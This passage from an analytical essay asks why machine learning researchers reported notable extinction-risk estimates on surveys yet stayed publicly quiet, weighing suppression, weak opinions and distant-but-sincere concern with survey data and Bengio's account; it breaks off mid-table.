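Fear of punishment is one reason for a high threshold. Another is pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group hold a view but each wrongly thinks that few others do. For example, when nobody understands a lecture, students may all stay silent because each sees the others sitting calmly and concludes that they followed it.

Fear of punishment and mistaken beliefs about what others think can each keep people quiet without the other. Employees who all dislike their boss, and all know it, may still say nothing because he can fire them. Students in a lecture hall may stay quiet even though nobody would punish a question, because they misjudge what the others are thinking. A worried researcher might have known that half his department agreed with him and still have feared a hostile reviewer, or he might have had kind colleagues and assumed they would find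 him odd.

In practice each makes the other worse. People who are afraid say nothing, and their silence makes everyone else who is worried feel more alone. Kuran argues in *Now out of Never*, his article on Eastern Europe in 1989, that people who hid their dislike of communist governments misled everyone, "including themselves", about the chances of a successful uprising. He explains that the mistake lasts because people know only their own minds and perhaps those of their family and close friends. Someone could poll everybody else, but that would take time and money, and most of the benefit would go to other people.

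The ESPAI was a poll of just this kind, which is a problem for the suppression view. If researchers were silent mainly because they misjudged one another, publishing the 2016 results should have helped, but the field stayed quiet for another five years. Perhaps fear was the main reason for the silence, since a published average does nothing to protect the next person who speaks. Perhaps few researchers read the results, or a median of 5% did not convince those who did that enough colleagues shared their concern.

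People can also conform without hiding anything, because they trust other people's judgment. Rasmusen complains that Kuran's theory does not fully account for this. The machine learning researcher David Krueger describes something like it in *Facing AI Extinction* (2023). Early in his career he knew the arguments that AI systems would seek power and resist shutdown, but he "figured researchers must have good reasons not to be worried". Such deference cannot explain a gap between private and public opinion, because someone who thought this way would have given a low number on an anonymous form too. But it would mean that the survey figures were lower than they would have been if researchers had thought the matter through for themselves.

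### Why machine learning might fit

After ten years in the field, Krueger concluded that researchers were unworried mainly for "cultural and historical" reasons. Several waves of hype had come to nothing, and by 2012 most AI researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence and were working on specific tasks such as autonomous driving. When people outside the field raised the danger again, researchers were too quick to call them ignorant and dismiss their worries as science fiction. A colleague who agreed with the outsiders could expect the same treatment.

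*Diary of a Doomer*, a first-hand account of the years around 2013 to 2016, describes how researchers often dismissed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as "philosophy". People in the writer's part of the field saw Russell as a practitioner of "good old-fashioned AI", the approach that machine learning had overtaken, and did not take his warnings seriously. If a textbook author could lose standing like this, a student had reason to be careful. By 2016 open mockery had mostly given way to politeness, but the writer still felt that people were treating him like a member of a cult and changing the subject.

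Russell blamed tribalism in an IEEE Spectrum article adapted from *Human Compatible*. He suspected that researchers who called superhuman AI impossible were following an instinct "to circle the wagons" against what they saw as attacks on their field. He quoted Etzioni accusing Musk and Stephen Hawking of Luddism, much as critics had called the 2015 research agenda "anti-AI." For a researcher, being called a Luddite amounts to being accused of disloyalty, which is worse than being told you are wrong.

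Employers also had commercial interests. Russell also quoted Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, telling Musk that people who argue against AI are arguing against safer cars and better medical diagnosis. Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at the company, often argued that machines would have no destructive drives unless people built them in. A Facebook researcher who publicly warned of extinction would have contradicted both men. But three founders of DeepMind had signed the 2015 open letter. Most of the researchers surveyed in 2016 worked in academia, where commercial pressure could reach them only through grants or hopes of an industry job.

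Worries about funding are easier to infer than to document. Russell recalled that after the accident at Chernobyl the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the earlier rate, and he concluded that engineers must take safety seriously if they want the benefits. A researcher who depended on grants could have drawn a more self-interested lesson from the same history, that talk of catastrophe can deprive a field of money.

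These accounts show that researchers faced pressure, but none is testimony that they were privately frightened. Russell thought his opponents were in denial and argued badly, but he did not claim that they secretly agreed with him. Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) comes closer, but the "quasi-taboo" it describes was on proposals to slow AI down, among people who already worried about extinction. One of them, Steven Byrnes, feared that pushing for regulation would make AI researchers see the safety community as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". Grace adds that people are often "already intellectually convinced" but have not let it change what they do, which sounds more like inertia than fear.

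The clearest statement that people found it hard to speak came after ChatGPT, in the preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence warning about extinction that many leading researchers signed in 2023. The organisers wrote that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and they wanted the statement to overcome this. They also wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts were worried, so that each would know it and know that the others knew it too. This second aim addresses pluralistic ignorance. The organisers evidently believed that both problems existed, but they were running a campaign and did not offer evidence of how common either was.

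### What should follow if concern was suppressed

If researchers were hiding their concern, they should express more of it anonymously than under their own names. Comparing survey answers with public statements does not quite test this, because everyone surveyed was asked about extinction risk, while most researchers are never asked about it in public. A fairer test would be to ask two random halves of a sample the same question and tell one half that their names would appear beside their answers. If researchers were suppressing concern, the named half should report less of it.

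The ESPAI's organisers could identify respondents, but a list experiment would hide which researchers were concerned, even from the organisers. Half of the respondents would see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half would see the same four and a fifth, such as "AI is at least 10% likely to cause human extinction". If the averages were 1.9 and 2.3, about 40% of researchers would agree with the fifth statement. If fear also affected researchers' answers on the survey form, the surveys understated concern, and a list experiment would give a higher figure than a direct question.

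If pluralistic ignorance contributed to the silence, we would also expect researchers to underestimate how worried their colleagues are. A survey could test this by asking them to guess their peers' median answer and comparing the guesses with the actual median. Accurate guesses would rule out pluralistic ignorance as a cause, but not fear.

Finally, if concern was suppressed, public warnings could multiply without any rise in private concern, as they did among the ten researchers. The increase should be sudden and begin with people who have little to lose. Warnings have multiplied. For example, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher's resignation post drew over 110 million views in September 2026. But the increase alone doesn't prove that researchers were hiding their concern before ChatGPT. If private concern rose as steeply as public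 warnings did, researchers may have changed their minds when they saw what the new systems could do.

### Can any silence be read as suppression?

Critics can reply that the suppression theory would explain whatever researchers do. Its supporters can attribute silence to fear, speaking out to the fear having lifted, and denials of past worry to continued concealment. The same reasoning would find suppressed concern in any group that talks about a subject less than its members' survey answers would suggest. Most people keep many opinions to themselves for reasons other than fear.

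Kuran himself warns that after a revolution, people exaggerate their part in it and claim to have lost faith in the old order earlier than they did, so observers overestimate how much hidden opposition there had been. The same could happen in AI. A researcher who now says that he was privately worried in 2018 may be remembering correctly, or he may be attributing to his younger self an opinion that has since become respectable. His recollection is much weaker evidence than a survey answer from 2018 would be.

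The gap between private concern and public silence does not favor suppression over the other two explanations, since all three take it as given. Support for suppression has to come from other evidence, such as records of researchers who suffered for speaking out or data on how well colleagues knew one another's views. The explanation also has to pass tests it could fail. For example, tenured researchers should have warned more often than equally worried students, because they had less to lose. If they were just as quiet, fear for one's career would be a poor explanation.

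It is also doubtful that researchers risked much by stating mild concern. *Diary of a Doomer* recalls that Bengio soon moved from calling the idea nonsense to calling it a valid concern that a few people should probably work on, though not a pressing one. The Slate Star Codex review of *Human Compatible* includes a passage that Russell quotes, in which "skeptics" and "believers" turn out to agree that a couple of bright people should start on the problem and nobody should panic or ban anything. A researcher who put the chance of disaster at 5% could have said the same in 2016, and respected colleagues would have agreed. Suppression is more plausible for those who put it at 50%, because they had no respectable way to say what they believed.

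The diary also has some evidence against hidden concern. At conferences, the writer told strangers that he worked on stopping AI from killing everyone, and asked if they were worried about it too. A typical answer was "not really", followed by a remark about the stranger's own research. Anyone who was secretly afraid would have found him a sympathetic listener. People may be reluctant to confide in someone they have just met, especially in a crowded hall, but the writer had these conversations many times and was struck by how little interest most researchers took in the question.

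## The case that the answers were weak opinions

The strangers who told the diarist "not really" may have been telling the truth. They may have had no opinion about extinction until they were asked for one, and kept none afterward, so any of them could have entered 5% on Grace's survey the following month without hiding anything either time. On this view, researchers had no private worry to conceal, and they were silent in public because they seldom thought about the risk.

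Survey researchers call an answer a non-attitude when the respondent has no settled opinion and makes one up on the spot. They had been arguing about non-attitudes for half a century before anyone surveyed the conference authors.

### Voters who might as well have tossed a coin

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse published an analysis of interviews from 1956, 1958 and 1960, in which the same Americans answered the same questions about policy. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two consecutive interviews. If they had answered at random, about 10 in 20 would have done so. Converse estimated that 18 in 20 members of Congress would take the same side both times.

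Ordinary changes of mind cannot explain the pattern. Suppose everyone had a real opinion and 35% switched sides between each interview and the next. By the third interview, only about 55% would hold their original opinion: the 42% who never switched and the 12% who switched and then switched back. Answers from the second interview should therefore predict those from the third better than answers from the first do. Converse found that both predicted them equally well.

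This happens when a minority has fixed opinions and everyone else answers at random each time. If 6 people in 20 have fixed opinions and the other 14 toss coins, about 13 will give the same answer in any two interviews, however far apart. A model with only these two groups fitted the answers to the most abstract question almost perfectly. That question was whether government or private business should supply things like housing and electric power. The model fitted a little less well on the other issues, where some people probably did change their minds.

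Converse also looked at respondents who had raised an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview. Their answers on that issue were much more stable, so the question was evidently clear enough for people who cared about it. According to the profile *Philip Converse*, he called the unstable views "non-attitudes" in a 1970 essay.

### A sample of whatever comes to mind

Two other political scientists, Zaller and Feldman (1992), accept in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* that people's answers are unstable, but they think most people have too many opinions rather than none. One respondent in a set of long interviews could not decide whether the government should guarantee incomes, because he thought the rich were undeserving and was also angry at welfare cheats. Converse's followers would say that he had no opinion, whereas Zaller and Feldman say that he had conflicting ones and that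 his answer depended on which he was thinking about.

They call a reason for favouring one side of an issue a "consideration", and they assume that most people hold considerations on both sides of most issues. They also assume that people answer a survey question by averaging the considerations on their minds at that moment, and that chance partly determines which ones those are, though recent thoughts are more likely to come up.

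Zaller and Feldman describe a teacher who emphatically told interviewers in May 1987 that the government should spend more because the schools were in crisis. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools. Both answers were sincere. Zaller and Feldman also cite a Cold War experiment in which 37% of Americans would let communist reporters work in the United States. The share rose to 73% when interviewers first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia.

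Expertise may not protect anyone from this. They note that question order and wording affect all types of respondents, not only the unsophisticated. They also expect that a person who rarely thinks about an issue, and must answer a series of questions quickly, may have only one consideration in mind.

### A researcher fills in the form

Conference authors are experts on whether a method will scale, and on that question they are comparable to Converse's congressmen. But when the question is whether a machine nobody has built will wipe out humanity at some unstated date, most of them are probably closer to the voters who were asked who should run the power stations. In 2016 they had about 12 minutes for the entire survey, and extinction was one of many topics.

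Zaller and Feldman wrote about choosing sides, but it is easy to stretch their theory to cover probabilities. Imagine a researcher with five considerations, each of which, taken alone, would lead him to give "extremely bad" a different probability:

- His own robot cannot reliably open a door: 0%.
- Earlier panics about technology came to nothing: 0%.
- People would notice trouble and switch the thing off: 1%.
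- Nobody knows how to write down what humans want: 10%.
- Cleverer species have not been kind to stupider ones: 20%.

Suppose he thinks of two of these and averages them. The ten possible pairs give 0, 0.5, 0.5, 5, 5, 5.5, 10, 10, 10.5 and 15%, with a median just over 5%. If everyone in a department shared these five considerations and answered this way, about four in ten would answer 10% or more and three in ten would answer less than 1%. The results would seem to show a field split between the alarmed and the dismissive, though everyone held the same considerations.

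These invented numbers show only that this could happen. They also cannot account for the respondents who gave the worst outcome at least a 50% chance, who are the hardest for the weak-opinion view to explain.

The layout of the question may also have influenced the answers, because dividing 100% among five boxes encourages respondents to put at least a little in each. Someone with no idea how to divide it might put 20% in each, and the mean answers in 2022 were not very far from that, all between 14% and 26%. The medians were further from it, so most respondents did something more deliberate than splitting the total evenly.

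### Why a typed number costs nothing

Respondents could type 10 as easily as 1. They staked no money on their answers, received the same payment whatever they wrote, and would not be asked a year later whether they still agreed. The organisers did not ask them to back up their predictions or say how the catastrophe would happen. Scientific American reports that Thomas Dietterich similarly doubted that most respondents were performing a careful risk analysis.

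Giving a public warning is harder than answering an anonymous survey, even if nobody punishes the person who gives it. A researcher who tells a lecture hall that his field has a one in ten chance of killing everyone will have to explain how, and his explanation has to survive a few questions. He may find that he doesn't have one, in which case he would keep quiet more out of ignorance than fear.

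This undermines a basic assumption of Kuran's theory, that people hold a private position that differs from their public one. A researcher who has no private position, or forms a new one each time someone asks, doesn't compromise his integrity by staying silent, because he has no settled view to misrepresent. There is also no hidden opposition waiting for someone to speak out first.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum essay *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* doubts that most machine learning researchers have any mental state that a probability of AI catastrophe would describe well, and thinks many of them don't consider literal extinction as an outcome. In the commenter's view, they will give a number if asked, but it isn't really "theirs". The essay's writer thinks disaster very likely but agrees with much of this, describing the most common attitudes in the field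 as medium-sized worry and "I haven't thought about it much".

The commenter's explanation differs from Converse's, though. The commenter thinks researchers distrust abstract argument and want data before they take an outcome seriously. That is a firm opinion about evidence, and people who hold it may consistently ignore extinction risk.

### "Half of AI researchers believe"

After ChatGPT's release, campaigners turned the survey into a slogan. The presenters of a talk called *The AI Dilemma* cited it three times, saying that half of over 700 top academics and researchers had given at least a 10% chance of human extinction from future AI, or from our inability to control it. Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* calls this false. Sundin's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* points out that only 162 people answered the question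 behind the claim, and refers readers to a fact-check by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. The survey did not convince Mitchell that half of AI researchers really believe there is a 10% chance that AI will kill us all.

The small sample is the weaker part of the complaint. The organisers picked those 162 people at random from the 738 respondents, so their answers should be within about eight percentage points of what the whole group would have said. On the separate long-run question, 48% of respondents gave 10% or more. But the slogan leaves out the people who never replied, drops the words about "disempowerment", and presents a survey answer as something researchers believe. If Converse's account fits these respondents, the last problem is the most serious, and a larger sample would not fix it.

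### Numbers without a basis

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that estimates of the probability of extinction by AI are personal judgements, or "feelings dressed up as numbers". An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes of similar drivers, but no set of past events resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they have a physical theory and thousands of small impacts to extrapolate from, but no comparable theory covers the future of technology and governments.

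A good track record also cannot tell us whose guesses about extinction risk to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability of an event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. Under the logarithmic rule, a standard way of scoring forecasts, it would take something like a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart with confidence. A forecaster can therefore exaggerate every remote danger and still score very well. Averaging many people's guesses does not help if they share a bias, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that AI researchers do, since believing that AI can change the world is a reason to go into the field.

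They accept extinction forecasting as an academic exercise, but they object to governments acting on the results and think policymakers should ignore aggregate figures from surveys of researchers.

All this shows that a number can be unjustified, but that doesn't make it a non-attitude, because people hold plenty of baseless beliefs firmly. Narayanan and Kapoor's own best example is a 2022 forecasting tournament in which AI experts and skilled forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The experts' median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 3% and the forecasters' was 0.38%, and few people changed their minds. The argument that such numbers are unjustified also applies to the quarter of conference authors who answered zero.

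Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the 2023 round and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that the survey emphasised "baseless speculation about human extinction" without naming a mechanism, and was vague about what the hypothetical AI could do and when. He thought such talk drew attention from more urgent problems. Van Erven clearly has strong opinions about AI risk, but his case shows that a respondent's answers can stay in the dataset after he has decided that the questions were not worth answering. He was one of 2,778 participants, and his regret doesn't show how many others felt the same.

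### What weak opinions should look like

The weak-opinion view makes predictions that differ from those of the suppression view, at least for people who gave high numbers:

| | If opinions were weak | If concern was suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes in wording | Large shifts in the answers | Small shifts |
| Earlier thought about the subject | Little | Enough to cause worry |
| Conduct that colleagues cannot see | No sign of concern | Some sign of concern |
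| The same person, asked again later | Often a very different number | Much the same number |

A person can be truly worried and still not know whether to write 5% or 15%, so a shift of that size when a question is reworded is little evidence of a weak opinion. A shift from "negligible" to "one in ten" would be stronger evidence. The organisers knew from earlier rounds that wording could affect the answers, and they asked some questions in several forms.

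Respondents also rated how much thought they had given to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, on a scale from "I can't remember thinking about this" to "a particular interest of mine". If their answers about extinction were weak opinions, most should have rated themselves near the bottom, though their median risk estimate need not differ from that of people who had thought more.

Private conduct is the most telling of the four, because public silence fits both explanations. A researcher who hid their fear could still read about the problem at home, move quietly towards safer projects or give money to people working on it, while one with a non-attitude would do none of this. *Four mindset disagreements* describes the field's visible concern as "wildly out of step" with half of the field seeing a 10% chance of catastrophe, but it does not examine private conduct, which is harder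 to observe.

The steady median of 5% in 2016 and 2022 is no evidence against weak opinions. In Converse's interviews, individuals could switch sides at random while the totals barely moved, and the ESPAI mostly surveyed different people each time. Converse tested for weak opinions by asking the same people again. The nearest equivalent would be to match individuals' extinction answers across surveys, as Zhang and colleagues did with 49 people's forecasts across three years.

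Some evidence suggests that researchers mostly raise other worries when nobody mentions extinction to them. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI* describes a later survey whose staff read thousands of written answers and found worries that were varied, immediate and social. People tend to mention their main worries first, so some respondents may still have sincerely put the risk of extinction at 5%, but the answers suggest it was rarely their main worry. Grace (2017) found that most of the 118 people who answered a question on the subject in the 2016 ESPAI thought concerns about AI rested largely on misunderstandings, though she added that they might still be concerned.

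### What Grace wanted the answers for

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, from October 2025, Grace says there is little reason to think the numbers are highly reliable, and calls them rough estimates that need more careful study. But people had often assumed or said that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, which would be reassuring if true. A survey in which researchers report real uncertainty removes that reassurance, whether or not their guesses are accurate. She adds that every policy on a new technology relies on somebody's guess about the future, and that many informed guesses are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge.

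This is a good answer to Narayanan and Kapoor, because an ill-founded worry is still a worry. It only partly answers Converse. The numbers don't have to be accurate to refute "nobody is worried", but some of them do have to reflect worry, and a 10% typed only because there was a box to fill in is not evidence of it.

Still, a few sincere answers would be enough to refute the claim Grace was disputing, that "nobody" was worried. Suppose only three in ten of the high answers were sincere, the same share as held fixed opinions in the coin-toss arithmetic for Converse's voters. The 48% of respondents who gave "extremely bad" at least a 10% chance in 2022 would then shrink to about 14%, or roughly a hundred people, which is far short of "half" but enough to refute the claim.

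## The case that concern was sincere but not pressing

Even if all the high answers were sincere, the people who gave them may have felt no urge to speak publicly. Someone who lives near a fault line may believe that a big earthquake is likely this century, say so when asked, and never write to a newspaper about it. On this view, the conference authors meant their answers but expected advanced AI to be decades away and to do more good than harm, and few of them knew what they would ask anyone to do about the risk.

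### Forty years away

The two ESPAI rounds before ChatGPT gave nearly the same date for a 50% chance of HLMI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports it as 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, though AI Impacts first reported the 2022 figure as 2059. A doctoral student who answered the 2022 survey at age 27 would be 65 in 2060.

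In 2016, 74 people described the most important misunderstandings behind public concern about AI. In the largest category AI Impacts identified among their answers, 13 people thought the public underestimated how far off general AI was at the current rate of progress. Two thought the public overestimated how far off it was. In 2022, according to Grace and colleagues, 59% of those asked attributed people's concerns about future AI risks to misunderstandings of AI research "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". A researcher who believes this has a reason not to tell newspapers about a 5% risk, because readers might mistake it for an imminent danger.

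The 2022 forecast that gave an even chance of HLMI by 2060 also gave a 10% chance by 2029, only seven years after the survey. The forecast averages individual ones, so a minority who expected HLMI very soon may account for much of that 10%. A belief that HLMI was far off cannot explain why those people were quiet.

### Hopeful people with nothing to demand

Most respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but many still saw a chance of disaster. In the 2023 round, 68% leaned towards good outcomes, and 48% of those optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. They made up about a third of all respondents, and more than half of the 58% who gave that outcome at least a 5% chance. That survey came after ChatGPT, but the averages from 2016 and 2022 lean the same way. A public warning about extinction would convey only the smaller part of what such a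 researcher thought.

A warning also usually comes with a demand. The signers of the 2017 letter on autonomous weapons could ask the United Nations to act on a particular kind of weapon. It was much harder to say what a government should do in 2016 about a machine that nobody knew how to build. Even in 2023, after a widely publicised open letter had called for a pause, researchers disagreed about how fast AI should progress. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity. About 35% chose slower, 38% faster and 27% the current speed. Most wanted more safety research, but the open letter of 2015 had already asked for that without mentioning extinction.

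### One researcher's arithmetic

A researcher might give HLMI a 20% chance of arriving within 20 years and, if it arrives, a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Multiplying the two gives a 1% chance that HLMI arrives in that time and leads to an extremely bad outcome.

The 20% is a fair guess at what a typical respondent believed in 2016, though answers depended on how the question was asked. Respondents asked for the probability of HLMI within 20 years gave a median of 10%. Those asked how many years it would take to reach a given probability gave medians of 15 years for a 10% chance and 40 years for a 50% chance, and a straight line between those points passes through about 18% at 20 years. The table gives the product for other combinations.

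| Chance of HLMI within 20 years | If 5% would end extremely badly | If 10% would | If 50% would |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 1% | 5% |
| 20% | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 5% | 25% |

The calculation assumes that HLMI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. Someone who thinks an early arrival would be worse, because there would be less time to prepare, would need to use a higher figure for arrival in the next 20 years than for arrival later.

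The silence of the researcher at 1% probably needs no special explanation. She thinks there is a 99% chance that no such catastrophe will begin in the next two decades, she has papers to write, and she doubts that a letter from her would change the remaining 1%. Most people who think a nuclear war is possible within their lifetimes don't campaign about it either, and we don't usually assume they are hiding their opinion.

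One objection is that a 1% chance of human extinction would count as an emergency in any other field. No engineer would open a bridge that had a 1% chance of collapsing under its first traffic, and extinction would kill everyone, not just the people on one bridge. With a world population of eight billion, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Bengio (2023) argues in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that the possible harm is large enough to take even a small probability of it seriously. The researcher also differs from the person worried about nuclear war because she works in the field that is trying to build the technology she fears.

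This is a good argument that she ought to have spoken, but a weaker one that she must have been hiding something. People often fail to act on small chances of enormous harm, and many scientists have a professional habit that makes this easier. Yoshua Bengio recalls a disagreement in 1939 over a nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi thought about 10% likely. Fermi thought the conservative course was to play the possibility down, while Leo Szilard thought it was to assume that the reaction would happen and take every precaution. A machine learning researcher with Fermi's idea of caution would say nothing about a 1% risk and feel that she was being responsible.

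The explanation is much weaker for the 9% of respondents in 2022 who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 50% or more. If they also gave HLMI the same 20% chance of arriving within 20 years, their estimates imply at least a 10% chance that it arrives by then and ends in disaster, a risk few people would think could wait.

### Whether a distant date is an excuse

Stuart Russell had already rejected the excuse that the danger was far off when he and Dafoe answered Etzioni's poll with the comparison to climate change. How early researchers should start depends on how long the work will take as well as on when the danger will arrive. If making HLMI safe takes 40 years, a researcher who expects HLMI in 40 years, around 2060, has no time to spare.

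The best argument for waiting is that early work may be wasted, since nobody can make a machine safe without knowing how it works. Russell's argument about what a system's objective leaves out doesn't depend on any particular design, so researchers could study the problem before anyone had built the machine. But a researcher could accept this and still doubt that a solution devised for the systems of 2016 would work on those of 2060.

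After reading Russell's argument, respondents said whether it identified an important problem, how hard the problem was, and how valuable it was to work on it "today, compared to other problems in AI". They also answered a separate question about safety research in general. The table combines answers that lean the same way.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The problem is very important, or among the most important in the field | 58% | 54% |
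| It is harder than other problems in AI | 57% | 57% |
| Working on it today is more valuable than working on other problems | 27% | 31% |
| Working on it today is as valuable | 33% | 39% |
| Working on it today is less valuable | 40% | 30% |
| Society should give safety research more priority | 69% | 70% |

About seven in ten wanted society to do more safety research, while about three in ten thought this central safety problem deserved their colleagues' time more than other problems did. The two opinions are compatible. If one person in a department of a hundred works on safety, a colleague could want five to do so and still think a sixth would be no more useful on safety than on computer vision. The question about safety research also covered far more than Russell's problem, including interpretability and policy.

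These answers fit the view that the problem was real but not yet pressing. They also make it harder to take the extinction figures at face value. A researcher who had multiplied even a 1% risk by the number of lives at stake would presumably have called work on the problem much more valuable than work on other problems, but only 8% did in 2022 and 9% in 2023. The rest may have doubted that early work would help, or may never have connected their extinction estimate with any question about what to do. The second possibility would again suggest that their opinions were weak, as discussed in the previous section.

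Nearer worries may also have crowded out distant ones. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, respondents rated how much concern eleven possible developments deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information, such as deepfakes, came top, and 86% said it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system whose goals had been set wrongly ranked seventh by extreme concern, though more than 30% still thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

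### Looking the other way

Bengio, one of the field's leaders, has described being in roughly this position. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (12 August 2023), he tried to explain why he had not worried earlier. He had read a preprint of Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* and understood "intellectually" its argument about the danger of losing control of superhuman AI. But he had not taken in what it meant for him or his career, and he went on feeling good about his work while "somehow looking the other way".

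His reasons at the time were close to those in the survey. He thought human-level AI was plausible but decades to centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He expected society to benefit greatly from AI long before the danger arrived. He also thought safety measures would be difficult to design, because the eventual machines would probably be quite unlike current ones. He was glad some people studied AI safety and was content to continue with his own research.

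He took public positions on other AI issues. He worked on the Montreal Declaration for responsible AI in 2017 and 2018, led an international working group on responsible AI from 2020 to 2022, and favoured rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He left extinction out of this work because he thought it would become relevant only in the distant future.

He also gives a reason besides distance. Accepting the argument would have meant questioning the value of his life's work, and he thinks people naturally tend to brush such thoughts aside or take comfort in reassuring arguments. Later that August he told Time how hard it was to realise that work he had meant for the good of humanity "may actually be catastrophic". A researcher who avoids a thought for this reason isn't hiding it from his colleagues, because he hasn't faced it himself.

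Kuran warned that people who change sides tend to claim they had private doubts all along. Bengio claims nearly the opposite, that he knew the arguments and was not worried, which is a less flattering account. It agrees with the diarist's recollection that Bengio used to call the risk a valid but not pressing concern. Still, he is one eminent researcher who was unusually free to say what he liked, and a student's reasons for silence may have been quite different.

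### How this differs from preference falsification

In Kuran's model, a person who conceals an opinion gives up some integrity for a better reputation. The researcher in the worked case makes no such trade, because her private opinion would also have been respectable in public. She could have told a journalist that AI would probably do great good, that there was a small chance of disaster much later, and that a few more people should study it. Anonymity would therefore make no difference to her answers, whereas a researcher who was falsifying his views should report more concern when nobody could identify him.

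Avoidance is harder to tell apart from concealment, since both leave something uncomfortable unsaid. But someone who has been avoiding the subject has to think it through before he speaks up, so his answers on an anonymous form should change too, while someone hiding a settled fear can speak up without changing them. Bengio's private view changed before he spoke up. Within a month or two of ChatGPT's release he was increasingly impressed by it, and he then saw further progress in its successor, GPT-4. His estimate for human-level AI fell from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He then signed the open letter calling for more caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4.

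His view was not a non-attitude either, because he had read a book on the subject and could follow the argument. For several years, though, this made no difference to what he did.

### What should follow if the date was the reason

If researchers kept quiet because HLMI seemed far off, warnings should become more common as its expected date gets closer, and they should come mainly from people whose own estimates have moved earlier. In the table, when the chance of HLMI within 20 years rises from 20% to 50%, a researcher who still thinks that 5% of such futures end terribly sees the risk over that period rise from 1% to 2.5%. Her answer to the long-run impact question would not change, because that question doesn't specify a date. A steady median of 5% alongside many more warnings would therefore fit this explanation as well as it fits suppression.

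Opinions about what to work on today should also change as forecasts shorten. Between 2022 and 2023, as the forecast date moved 13 years closer, the share of respondents who thought Russell's problem less valuable than other problems fell from 40% to 30%. But the share who thought it at least as valuable had already risen from a third in 2016 to 60% in 2022, while the forecast date moved by only a year, so something other than shorter forecasts had raised their opinion of it.

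The two explanations predict that different people would speak first. If fear kept researchers quiet, tenured and retired researchers would lead, whatever dates they expect. If HLMI simply seemed too far off, a student who expects it in ten years would be more outspoken than a professor who expects it in fifty and gives the same odds of disaster. Bengio's case fits both explanations, because he had a secure position and a new estimate of when HLMI would arrive. It would be more informative to see what happened if researchers came to expect HLMI several decades later. Those who had spoken because of the date would probably lose interest, while those who had spoken because their colleagues were speaking would have no reason to stop.

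## Whether the answers hold up when the question changes

The argument that researchers saw the danger as distant depends on their estimate of an even chance of HLMI by about 2060, and that estimate shifts by decades when the organisers ask the question differently. The 5% median for an extremely bad outcome has changed much less. That may be because researchers believe it. But people may also write 5% when they think something is unlikely and don't want to rule it out, in which case the figure would be stable even if they had given it little thought.

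### Two dates for one event

The ESPAI organisers asked in two ways when machines would outperform people. Some respondents gave dates for HLMI, which is defined by tasks. Others gave dates for full automation of labour, which requires machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The organisers told both groups to ignore whether anyone would adopt the machines. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together.

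In 2022 the aggregate forecast gave an even chance of HLMI by 2060 and of full automation by 2164. In 2023 the dates were 2047, based on answers from 1,714 people, and 2116, based on 774. Grace and colleagues found a gap of more than sixty years in every round from 2016 to 2023, and they do not know what causes it. One possible cause is that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Another is that people asked about full automation first considered four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about jobs that are hard to automate may well have led them to give later dates.

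The organisers also asked about timing in two ways. They asked half of the respondents how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years, and the other half how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The team then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. In 2022 the first group put a 50% chance of HLMI 46 years away, and the second group put it 29 years away. In 2023 the figures were 34 and 17. The gap was 17 years both times, and because the organisers assigned the question format at random, it can't come from one group holding different views.

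One person could easily produce both results, sincerely giving two answers that can't both be right. Asked for the probability within fixed numbers of years, she might write 5% for 10 years, 15% for 20 years and 45% for 40 years, which puts the 50% point a little beyond 40 years. Asked instead when the probability will reach 50%, she might think 25 years sounds reasonable.

Grace and colleagues do not know which format gives better forecasts, so they weight the two equally. Their date of 2060 is a compromise between 2051 and 2068. A doctoral student aged 27 in 2022 would be 56 at the earlier date and 73 at the later one. This difference makes the distance explanation less certain but does not refute it, because the date for a 50% chance was decades away under every version of the question in 2022.

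### The same risk in four wordings

Researchers' estimates of the risk could be just as sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues tested this in 2023 with four questions. Nearly everyone answered the question about AI's long-run impact, and each person also answered one of three questions about human extinction or disempowerment, assigned at random. Two of those three dated from 2022, and the new one added a 100-year time limit.

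| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
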